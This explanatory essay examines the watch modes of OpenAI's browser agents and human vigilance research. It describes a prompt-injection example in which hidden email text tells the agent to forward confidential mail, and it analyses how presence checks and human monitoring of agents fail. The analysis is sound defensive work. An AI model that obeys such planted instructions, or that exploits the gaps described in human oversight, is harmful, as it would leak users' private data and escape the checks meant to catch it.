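# Human vigilance limits in watch modes for browser agents

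## Why a browser agent would need someone to watch it

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms on a user's behalf. A user might ask one to fill a grocery basket or answer the meeting requests in an inbox, and leave it to navigate the websites itself. OpenAI released three browser agents in 2025: Operator in January, ChatGPT agent in July and the web browser ChatGPT Atlas in October. All three had a watch mode, which paused the agent on certain sensitive sites unless the user appeared to be watching. The reasoning was that a person would then be on hand to catch a mistake or an attack.

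None of the three products is still available. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and states further down that the Operator website has closed. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. The idea behind watch mode, that a person should look on while a machine does the work in case it goes wrong, is older than these products and has outlasted them.

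### What the agent does, and with whose authority

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator, which worked in a loop. The software takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's input. The model reasons in writing about the next step, with earlier screenshots and actions still available to it, and issues an action such as a click, a scroll or some typing. The software carries out the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard and takes another screenshot. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

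Suppose a user asks for draft replies to this week's meeting requests. The agent opens the inbox, finds a message that looks like a request, opens and reads it, clicks "reply" and types a draft. Then it goes back for the next one. Each step is a separate small action, and a user watching sees a pointer moving around a page and text appearing in boxes. While the agent worked, Atlas showed two buttons, one to take control and one to stop the agent.

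An agent must be signed in to work in an inbox. A website recognises a signed-in visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, so whoever operates that browser can do what the account holder can do. ChatGPT agent ran in a remote browser. When it reached a login page, it paused while the user took over and typed the password, then continued. OpenAI explained that the cookies persisted into later sessions. Atlas's agent worked in the user's own browser and could use sites where the user had already signed in.

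A browser agent can do more harm when it is logged in. An agent that only reads public pages while logged out may return a wrong answer or waste twenty minutes. With access to a user's mailbox and cloud drive, the same agent can forward private correspondence, delete files or change account settings. Email access is especially risky because other services send password-reset codes there. Atlas offered a logged-out mode for this reason. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes an agent that, in this mode, ignores existing cookies and doesn't log into any account without the user's specific approval. The mode is safer but much less useful, because an agent that can't open a user's mail can't answer their meeting requests.

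### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

Two different things can go wrong in the inbox. One is a prompt injection, which is text or images in a page, email or file that an agent wrongly obeys as if they were its user's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages, except that the target is the AI system instead of the person.

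Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example that fits the meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's enquiry but contains white text on a white background, which the user cannot see but the agent can read. The hidden text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the agent complies, it sends the user's private emails to that address while the user waits for the drafts.

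Prompt injection can work because the user's request and the attacker's text both reach the model as input, and nothing in the text proves who wrote it. The model has to judge which instructions carry authority. Developers train models to make that judgement well and add automatic monitors to catch what the models miss, but OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic points out that browsing makes the problem worse because an agent meets untrusted material everywhere on the web, including in advertisements, embedded documents and emails, and because it can take many different actions that an attacker could exploit.

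A browser agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by misreading the request or the page and doing something the user did not want. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the product, lists some mistakes from the company's own trials: an email sent to the wrong recipient, the wrong dish in a food order, labels removed from a batch of emails, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

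OpenAI's Operator document treats prompt injection as a special category of model mistake, while its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists attacks and mistakes as separate risks. The difference matters to someone watching the screen mainly because an attack, unlike a mistake, can be designed to be hard to see. An attacker can choose the wording, timing and disguise, and can try again with another email if the first one fails. But the watcher does not have to work out which of the two is happening. If the agent is sending an email to a stranger, that is a reason to press "stop" whether the cause is a hidden instruction or a model mistake.

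### Watching compared with approving

Watch mode is a setting in which the agent works on certain sites only while the user appears to be watching, and otherwise pauses. Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page. It then showed a notice with the site's name, a warning that the site handled sensitive data, and a choice between keeping the task paused and monitoring it. OpenAI justified the rule by the harm a mistake could do. On an email service, for instance, the agent might inadvertently share something private. Any such setting needs a presence check, which is the test a product uses to decide whether someone is watching, and the three products did not all use the same one.

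An alternative to watch mode is an approval prompt, in which the agent asks the user to allow or refuse a specific action before taking it. Operator had both. After drafting an email, for example, it would ask whether to send it. OpenAI said these confirmations were meant to let the user double-check the work before it became permanent, while watch mode was meant to let the user catch mistakes directly.

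With an approval prompt, the user makes one decision about an action that the prompt describes, and can do something else until it appears. Watching requires continuous attention, with no indication of when it will matter or what the trouble will look like, so ten minutes of agent work takes ten minutes of the user's time.

Approval prompts and watch mode also differ in what happens when the user does nothing. An email that needs approval isn't sent until the user responds. In watch mode, the agent continues as long as the presence check passes, because a user who is satisfied with what the agent is doing gives the product the same input as one who is daydreaming.

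Approval takes less effort from the user than watch mode and is safer by default, but a prompt protects only against the actions that trigger it. An agent that mistakes a hidden instruction for its user's wish may not request approval. Some harm also comes from actions too small to trigger a prompt, such as typing personal details into a web form that doesn't need them. OpenAI named watch mode as a remedy for cases where ChatGPT agent "fails to get user confirmation when it should", which makes the watcher a backstop for the prompts. The company also listed it as a safeguard against harmful requests from users, though there it could do little more than slow people down, since the person watching would be the one who made the request.

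The launch of Atlas immediately raised the question of how much it relied on the user to watch the agent. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, posted on launch day, the independent software developer Willison (2025) wrote that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be a user carefully watching the agent at all times. The next day, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, published a fuller account, and Willison then added an update to his post. According to Fortune (2025), Stuckey listed watch mode as one of several measures, along with systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

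Current products tend to rely on user approval. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a successor that keeps working after the user has closed the computer, and stops when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, by default screens its own actions and pauses only for those that need the user's consent; a stricter setting asks the user to approve every action. Yet Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also tells people to stay alert for suspicious behaviour, such as a visit to an unexpected website, and to stop the task immediately if they see it, which requires them to watch.

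### What counts as catching a problem

Research on people who monitor screens and instruments has standard terms for success and failure that apply to browser agents with little change. A signal is an action by the agent that the user would not want, or the visible start of one. The user reports a signal by pausing the agent, stopping it or taking control.

A hit is a real signal that the user reports, such as when the agent starts to forward a confidential email and the user presses "stop". If the user lets the email go, whether from inattention or because it looked like part of the job, that is a miss. A false alarm is a report when there was no signal. For example, the user stops the agent when it opens an unfamiliar page, but the page is the calendar of the person who asked for the meeting. In the fourth case, nothing is wrong and the user leaves the agent alone. This will make up most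 of the time spent watching a reasonably good agent.

A watcher can't be judged only by how many problems they catch, because a user who stopped the agent at every click would miss nothing but would also get no replies drafted. Researchers therefore measure how well an observer can tell trouble from normal work separately from how readily the observer raises the alarm. Browser agents add another difficulty, because a user notices a false alarm at once, when the task has stopped for no reason, but may never discover a miss. The drafts arrive as ordered, the forwarded mail sits in a folder the user seldom opens, and the session seems like another that didn't need watching.

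### Four steps that must all hold

The case for watch mode is that a person watching the agent can intervene. This sounds self-evident, but the full argument has four steps.

1. Presence: the user is at the screen when the agent goes wrong.
2. Attention: the user who is present is attending to the agent's work.
3. Detection: the user who is attending notices the problem and recognises it as one.
4. Intervention: the user who has detected the problem stops the agent in time.

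Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. A user can be present without paying attention, for example by reading a message on a phone while sitting in front of the right tab. Detection is harder than it may seem in the white-text example because the instruction is invisible. The user has to notice the forwarding among many similar clicks in the same mailbox, and then recognize that it isn't part of the task. Intervention depends on the intervention window, the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the moment the action can no longer be undone. The window may stay open for days after a file is deleted if the service keeps a recycle bin, but for an email to an attacker it closes when the agent clicks "send".

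Some invented numbers show what happens when four such steps depend on one another. Say that when an agent goes wrong on a watched site, the user is present 0.9 of the time. Of the users who are present, 0.6 are attending. Of those attending, 0.5 detect the problem, and of those who detect it, 0.7 stop the agent in time. Then the chance that the user prevents the harm is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.19

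or a little less than one in five. No single step is worse than a coin toss, but the whole chain is much worse than that, because every other step loses some of the cases that detection could have saved. Each number is conditional on the step before it. The 0.7, for example, describes only users who have already noticed the problem, and says nothing about users in general. That is what makes it legitimate to multiply them, even though the steps are far from independent of one another.

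A one-in-five chance that the user prevents a harm is still useful, because the chain covers only harms that get past the model's training and the automatic monitors. OpenAI claimed only that watch mode and its companion measures against attackers served as "speed bumps". Watch mode might also improve the odds considerably. If only 0.3 of users would have stayed at the screen without it, the same chain would have come to about 0.06, and the pause would have tripled the number of harms that users prevent.

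But the pause directly affects only presence. Even a perfect presence check would raise the 0.9 in this example to 1 and the result from 0.19 to 0.21. The remaining losses occur while people are sitting in front of the screen.

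## What the products checked, and what they could not check

Software cannot directly detect whether someone is paying attention. It can detect which tab is active in a window and when the user last moved the mouse or pressed a key, so a presence check can only estimate attention from signals like these. OpenAI used different signals in different products, and explained some of its choices more fully than others.

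### Three versions of one rule

Operator had the strictest presence check that OpenAI described. It paused when the user became inactive or left the page on OpenAI's website that showed the agent's remote browser. The system card gave no idle limit and didn't define activity. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Operator* (2025), named email and financial services as the kinds of site that needed close supervision.

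On a bank's website, watch mode applied only to tasks that Operator did not refuse. OpenAI had trained the agent to decline banking transactions, and on artificial test cases it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI also let users run several tasks at once, such as ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite on Hipcamp. That pairing works because neither site is the kind OpenAI described as sensitive. If the two tasks were in two separate mailboxes, a user who switched between them would always leave one of the agents paused.

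ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that users had to actively supervise certain tasks. The product's help page similarly mentions "requiring user supervision on certain sites", but OpenAI neither listed the sites there nor explained how the product judged whether someone was supervising.

This agent was also harder to follow by eye. OpenAI gave it a virtual computer with both a text-based and a visual browser, and let it fetch calendar data through an API, a direct connection between programs, so some of its work involved no pointer moving across a page. Users could also set a task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. If a scheduled task reached a site that required watching while the user was asleep, it presumably had to wait, but the help page doesn't say.

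When OpenAI launched Atlas, it announced that on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions" the agent would pause to make sure the user was watching. A day later, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, explained how Atlas checked this in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Watch mode alerted the user that the site was sensitive and required them to "have the tab active to watch the agent do its work". If the user moved away from the tab, the agent paused.

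OpenAI repeated Stuckey's wording in November 2025 and compared watching the agent on a bank's site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Neither statement mentions inactivity. As worded, the Atlas rule was looser than Operator's, because a user could leave the tab open, walk out of the room and still comply. OpenAI kept the rule on its Atlas help page until at least June 2026, a few weeks before the browser shut down.

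The descriptions also differ on which sites watch mode covered. OpenAI named email as a covered category for Operator in January 2025 and again in May. For Atlas it gave financial institutions as its example, and users could not tell from that whether watch mode also covered their email.

### Whether the check ran at all

A presence check does nothing on a site that the product doesn't recognise as sensitive. Willison tried Atlas on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online banking site. Neither seemed to trigger watch mode, and the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application.

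This was one person's quick test of two sites, the day after launch. Atlas had probably not classed either site as sensitive, since Willison saw no warning. But under the wording of the rule, switching applications may not have counted as moving away, because a tab can stay active in its own window while the user types in a different program. Either way, a bank was the one kind of site that OpenAI had named in its announcement. Willison thought watch mode sounded reasonable in theory, but wanted to see it working before he counted it as a real protection.

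The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly worried in *Cloud Compute Atlas* that some sensitive sites would go unidentified, so the agent would not pause on them. The four-step chain of presence, attention, detection and intervention assumes that the agent goes wrong on a watched site. If only half of the serious trouble happens on watched sites, the invented figure of 0.19 for harms prevented falls to about 0.09, however well users behave.

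### Delegating a task and watching it

OpenAI sold these products as a way to hand over work. In the Atlas announcement, it looked forward to a web where people could "delegate the routine and stay focused on what matters most". During the launch livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the agent, "You can watch it or you don't have to", according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). But the Atlas announcement also advised users to monitor the agent's activities, and on sensitive sites watch mode required them to do so for the work to get done.

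Futurism pointed out that following OpenAI's advice to monitor the agent meant watching for ten minutes while it put three items in an Amazon cart, or sixteen minutes while it found flights. Mowshowitz would have let the agent use social media while he watched, but asked, "if you're watching it then what's the point?" He had already given up on ChatGPT agent, partly because having to watch it constantly cancelled out the time it saved.

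OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, record that in February 2026 the company reduced the agent's "laziness" so that it would persist with tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. At half a minute per email, 200 emails would take an hour and forty minutes, and on a watched site the user would have had to keep the tab active throughout. The notes up to March 2026 list no accompanying change to watch mode.

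### What OpenAI measured

The Operator system card gives some idea of how many errors a watcher might have to catch. Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes, and the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe.

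Three of those five errors, the misdirected message and two bulk removals of labels, happened in email, where watch mode would have applied. Even if the hundred prompts had been a random sample of real tasks, five serious errors would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI credited confirmations with cutting the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that cut applied evenly to serious errors, they would still occur in roughly one in 200 tasks. Someone who gave Operator one task of this kind every working day would then encounter a serious error about once every nine or ten months, and would have to be watching properly that day to catch it.

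To test for prompt injection, OpenAI put together 31 scenarios that software could score, each of which had fooled some earlier version of the model. With no safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding instructions to its prompt lowered that to 47%, and the final, trained model was susceptible in 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025. An addendum to that model's system card (OpenAI, 2025) reported 20% on the same test, a difference of about one scenario.

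These percentages don't describe ordinary browsing, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before. It also cautioned that not every scenario was a real concern. Its staff reviewed the final model's results by hand and found one truly concerning case, which an automatic monitor caught. OpenAI added that this example "is also covered by watch mode".

"Covered" is a weaker claim than "caught" because it means only that the rule applied in that situation, so the agent would have paused if no user had been present. The system card has no figure for how often a user who was present would have noticed the attack. The May addendum lists watch mode among the safeguards against both injections and mistakes, but doesn't measure its contribution either.

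OpenAI could test its model and its monitor by running them on prepared cases. To test watch mode, it would have needed to have people watch the agent make errors and count how many they stopped. Neither document reports such a trial. The published figures therefore show that the agent made errors, but not how many of them people watching would have caught.

### Claude in Chrome asks for approval instead

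The documentation for Anthropic's extension, earlier called Claude for Chrome, describes no equivalent of watch mode. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* described approvals and automatic screening, but no pause when the user looks away. The user picks one of three modes from a menu.

"Manually approve", or Manual, works differently in the two versions of the side panel. In the classic panel, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves it, Claude acts on its own within the plan but asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. There, Claude asks before each action instead of proposing a plan, and the user can allow only that action, allow everything on the website, or refuse.

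In "Automatically approve" (Auto) mode, Claude checks each action for signs of danger, such as a prompt injection or private data leaving the user's accounts, and blocks what it judges unsafe. It then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user what to do. If it keeps blocking actions, it goes back to asking permission for every step. Auto is the default in the Cowork panel. Max and Team subscribers already had that panel in August, and Pro subscribers were due to get it within weeks. The guide gives no default for the classic panel.

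"Skip all approvals", or Skip, turns off both the questions and the automatic review. Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task. Some limits are supposed to apply in every mode. For example, Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website, and it may not make purchases or permanently delete emails. The ban on permanent deletion rules out one action that would leave a watcher no time to intervene.

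If the user leaves in Manual mode, the agent stops at the next request and waits. Manual is stricter than watch mode in one respect, because the user has to act, not just be present, for the work to continue. In Auto, the agent continues, and Claude reviews each action in the user's place. For tasks involving money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises Auto users to "stay close and review what Claude does" or switch to Manual. The guide describes nothing that would make users stay close.

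### From watched sites to unattended work

OpenAI's watch modes disappeared with the products that had them. The company announced the end of its Atlas browser in July 2026. Sarwar (2026), in *OpenAI is killing ChatGPT Atlas browser*, connected the decision to a shift of focus towards ChatGPT Work, a product for longer, multi-step tasks. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, noted that the browser had lasted only ten months.

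OpenAI moved agent features from Atlas to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Google Chrome extension, according to tportal's *OpenAI odustaje od vlastitog web preglednika. Evo čime će ga zamijeniti*, a Croatian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The same article places Atlas's closure a few months after an OpenAI executive had told her team to cut back on side projects. These are reasons for closing a browser, but they don't explain why its successor in the cloud works without watch mode, and it would be guesswork to treat the change as OpenAI's judgment of watch mode.

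The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work runs on a separate computer in OpenAI's cloud, so it keeps running after the user leaves. OpenAI doesn't list the user's absence as a reason for the browser to pause.

The cloud browser asks the user for permission at certain points instead of relying on someone to watch it. By default, it asks before visiting a new website. Users can change this so that ChatGPT checks the address itself and asks only when something seems unsafe, or so that it never asks, which OpenAI does not recommend. Even when it has permission to visit a site, ChatGPT is supposed to ask separately before doing anything there that is hard to reverse or that makes a financial or legal commitment, such as a payment or a confirmed booking.

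When the agent reaches a supported login page, it stops. A second model checks the login request for signs of phishing, and the agent then presents a secure form. The password goes to the remote browser without passing through the model that runs the agent, and the session stays signed in for future tasks until it expires. OpenAI introduced this feature in late August 2026, and Voorhees (2026) tried it the next day for *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*.

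An agent can now work inside a signed-in account with nobody looking, which watch mode existed to prevent on sensitive sites. One of OpenAI's examples is reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. Under Operator's rule, an agent doing that on a watched site would have stopped when the user stepped away. The cloud browser continues until it reaches a step where it recognises that it should ask the user. If it enters a wrong figure in an ordinary field, the user may learn of it only by checking the result.

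Another OpenAI product asks users to be present without checking that they are. The Chrome extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets Codex work in the user's own signed-in browser, including in Gmail. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* says that Codex asks before it uses each new website. It also tells users to avoid sending highly sensitive data through browser tasks unless the data is required and "you are present to review each prompt". Here, being present means being available to answer Codex's questions, and the document doesn't describe any check that the user is available.

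### Four users that a presence check can misjudge

The weaknesses of watch mode's presence checks are easiest to see through an example. Suppose four people each ask an agent to work through the meeting requests in an inbox with watch mode on, and only the last of them is reading what it does.

The table compares two simple checks. One passes as long as the agent's tab is in view, which is how OpenAI described the check in Atlas. The other passes only if the user has recently moved the mouse or pressed a key on the agent's page, which is one plausible reading of Operator's rule about inactive users.

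| What the user is doing | Tab in view | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|
| Working on one monitor while the agent's tab stays open on another | Agent continues | Agent pauses after the idle limit |
| Reading a phone in front of the agent's tab | Agent continues | Agent pauses after the idle limit |
| Moving the mouse over the page without reading it | Agent continues | Agent continues |
| Reading every step and sitting still | Agent continues | Agent pauses after the idle limit |

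An ideal check would pause the agent for the first three users and let it continue for the fourth. The tab check lets it continue for all four, so it gives the correct result only for the fourth. The activity check correctly pauses the agent for two of the first three, after a delay, but it also pauses it for the fourth, the only user doing what watch mode requires.

Using a second monitor is common. Mowshowitz works almost exclusively on three screens, with room for six windows, and liked being able to let an AI tool work while he did other things. If he kept the agent's tab at the front of its own window on a side screen, he would keep passing a tab check even if he never looked at it. An activity check would work better here, provided it ignored typing in other windows. If it counted any input to the computer, it would register a user writing a report on the main screen as supervising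 the agent.

The person reading a phone and the person sitting still are a harder problem. In both cases the tab is in view and nobody is touching the mouse or keyboard. The product receives the same input from both, so any rule based on that input must either let both continue or pause both.

A shorter idle limit reduces how long the agent can run unwatched, but it interrupts attentive users more often. In ten minutes of agent work, a 30-second limit stops the agent before the phone reader has left it unwatched for longer than that, but the attentive user has to restart it about twenty times. A five-minute limit interrupts the attentive user once, halfway through, but the phone reader can miss five minutes of activity in someone's mailbox.

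Users also learn to avoid the interruptions. An attentive user who has restarted the agent several times will probably discover that moving the mouse occasionally prevents the pause. From then on, the product can't distinguish that user from the person in the third row, who moves the mouse and reads nothing. Once moving the mouse becomes a habit, it will keep the agent running even when the user isn't paying attention.

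The checks still have some use. Both of OpenAI's rules would stop the agent if someone started a task on a watched site and then opened another tab to read the news. Operator's rule would also stop it if they left the tab open and went to make coffee. These may well be the most common ways of not watching, though OpenAI published no figures on how often either pause occurred.

A camera that tracked the user's eyes could distinguish someone reading their phone from someone watching the screen without moving, but it would also film people while they deal with their bank accounts. OpenAI's descriptions of the three products don't mention such a camera. Even an eye-tracking camera would have trouble distinguishing a user who is reading the recipient's address from one who is looking at the inbox but thinking about dinner.

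## How detection falls during a long watch

Even a user looking straight at the agent's work has to keep noticing things for as long as the agent runs, and people do this badly when almost nothing happens. They get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Psychologists have measured it since the 1940s and agree far more about the decline than about its cause.

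### Mackworth's clock test

In the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. The operators were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The search for a cause began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth started studying the problem for the Royal Air Force, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). He published his experiments in 1948.

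*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the clock-like device that Mackworth's volunteers watched. A six-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface, advancing the same distance every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the volunteers had to report these double steps. Shalev gives the rate as 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both could be right if each half-hour included ten minutes without a signal. About one movement in 100 was a signal at Shalev's rate, and about one in 150 at Gizmodo's.

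Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between. Performance dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, except among people who took the break, who recovered completely. The National Research Council chapter reports a drop in accuracy of about 10 percent, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The loss is smaller than the experiment's fame might suggest, but the task was also about as simple as a watch can be, with one display and one kind of signal, which the volunteers knew in advance.

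Mackworth gave some of the two-hour watchers something else to attend to. One group waited for instructions by telephone and received only one message, after an hour, to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals then, but this had no effect on their performance.

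The phone call may have helped by motivating people, as Shalev presents it, or by interrupting them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, count the call as an interruption and add that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They also describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A presence check that stops the agent every five minutes might therefore help a user who is attentive but sitting still, though clicking to resume is a much shorter break than 30 seconds.

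### How soon the fall begins

Detection usually starts to fall within the first half hour of a watch, which matters because many browser sessions last only minutes. According to the National Research Council chapter, detection in the experiments that followed Mackworth's typically reached its low point 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, the loss appeared within the first few minutes. When one researcher had people monitor three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal onward.

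In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), participants judged 900 items in 18 minutes, or one every 1.2 seconds. Their measured ability to tell targets from non-targets fell by 1.09 on a standardised scale between the first and last tenth of the task, a large effect. It fell by 0.40 among participants who received periodic feedback on their performance.

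Detection declines more steeply when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, and no one watching a browser agent has to judge 50 actions a minute. Shalev also leaves open whether a decline over a few minutes of demanding work is the same phenomenon as Mackworth's decline over an hour of boredom. The short experiments show that attention can decline within minutes, but we can't infer from them how much it would decline during a ten-minute session with an agent.

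### Two ways to miss more signals

Someone who fails to stop an agent may have noticed nothing odd, or may have noticed something and decided it was probably fine. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers adopted in the early 1960s, separates these cases. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell signal from non-signal. The criterion is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a signal.

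Suppose that each of the agent's actions strikes the user as more or less suspicious, and that we can place this suspicion on a scale. Ordinary actions average 0 and unwanted actions average 2, and both kinds scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, written d′. The user stops the agent whenever the suspicion exceeds a threshold, which represents the criterion. Then

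hit rate = Φ(d′ − threshold)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−threshold)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1, the user stops Φ(1), or 84%, of the unwanted actions and Φ(−1), or 16%, of the ordinary ones. The table shows what happens if something about the user then changes.

| State of the user | Sensitivity | Threshold | Hits | False alarms |
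|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant to report | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Less able to tell the difference | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |
| Not attending to 18% of the actions | 2 while attending | 1 while attending | 69% | 13% |

A higher threshold and a lower sensitivity cut the hits by the same amount, so someone who counted only hits could not tell them apart. The false alarm rate drops to 7% if the user has become more reluctant to report, but stays at 16% if the user has become worse at distinguishing trouble from normal work.

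Klein and Feltmate emphasise that people may also stop attending for part of the watch. A user who daydreams through 18% of the agent's actions reports nothing while daydreaming, so hits and false alarms both fall by 18%. A researcher who put these lower figures into the formulas would wrongly conclude that sensitivity had fallen to about 1.6 and the threshold had risen to about 1.1. In the four-step chain, such a lapse belongs to the attention step, while lower sensitivity or a higher threshold belongs to the detection step.

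A high threshold can be reasonable when unwanted actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is unwanted, a user with a threshold of 1 will stop the agent needlessly about 160 times per 1,000 actions. Raising the threshold to 1.5 still leaves about 67 needless stops, which few people would tolerate. A threshold of 3 reduces them to about one, but at the same sensitivity the user catches only 16% of the unwanted actions. A user may therefore miss most unwanted actions even while paying full attention.

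### Does sensitivity really fall?

Researchers have disagreed about this since they first applied the theory to vigilance. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute from two experiments published in 1963. One found that watchers demanded more evidence as time passed, and the other found that they became less able to detect the signal. By 1977, a review had found that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline, and often all of it. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

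The psychologist Raja Parasuraman then argued that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listened for a tone that was slightly louder than usual, and their sensitivity declined only when the tones came fast.

A larger analysis by See and colleagues in 1995 found the loss in many tasks outside Parasuraman's combination, which made it seem much more general. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.71.

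That result depends on how well the studies measured false alarms, and *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains that people raise almost none in many vigilance tasks. Suppose a watcher sees 200 ordinary events in each half of a session and raises no false alarms in either, while the hit rate falls from 84% to 69%. If the watcher has become more reluctant to report, false alarms should fall too, but they can't go below zero. The standard calculation then attributes the whole decline to sensitivity, even if sensitivity hasn't changed.

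Thomson and colleagues gave people words and asked them to respond to four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, which were animals without four legs that tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity fell when the researchers analyzed all the words. When they compared only the targets with the lures, sensitivity held steady and only the criterion changed. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the earlier literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

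Newer methods have so far given mixed results. One group of researchers plotted detection against signal strength early and late in the session, and found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. But when another group applied the same method to a large existing dataset, lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that lapses and scarce false alarms can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but that it would go too far to deny that it ever falls.

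If lapses do explain much of the decline, that is bad news for presence checks in particular, since they can't detect a wandering mind.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, however long they have been watching. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

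The tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is separate from the vigilance decrement, which is a fall in detection over the course of a session. The tasks used to study the two effects also differ. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments soon disappear, whereas someone screening an X-ray can look at it until they decide to move on. The two effects can still occur together. In a 1969 vigilance experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, targets made up between 2% and 36% of the displays. People reported a smaller share of the targets when they were rare and as the session went on, but sensitivity stayed the same throughout.

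*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, is the best summary of the evidence. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter (a standardised effect of 1.80), but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include, and the most extreme effects came from small studies, which can be a sign that journals received or published mainly striking results.

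Caruso and colleagues also found that the criterion shifted more when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Users of a browser agent get no such feedback after each click, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity shifts their criterion.

Rarity may reduce detection most when targets are rarer than ordinary experiments can test. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers,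 so it isn't limited to volunteers who don't care about the result.

A new experiment suggests that much of the effect comes from mind-wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a coloured T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the two groups.

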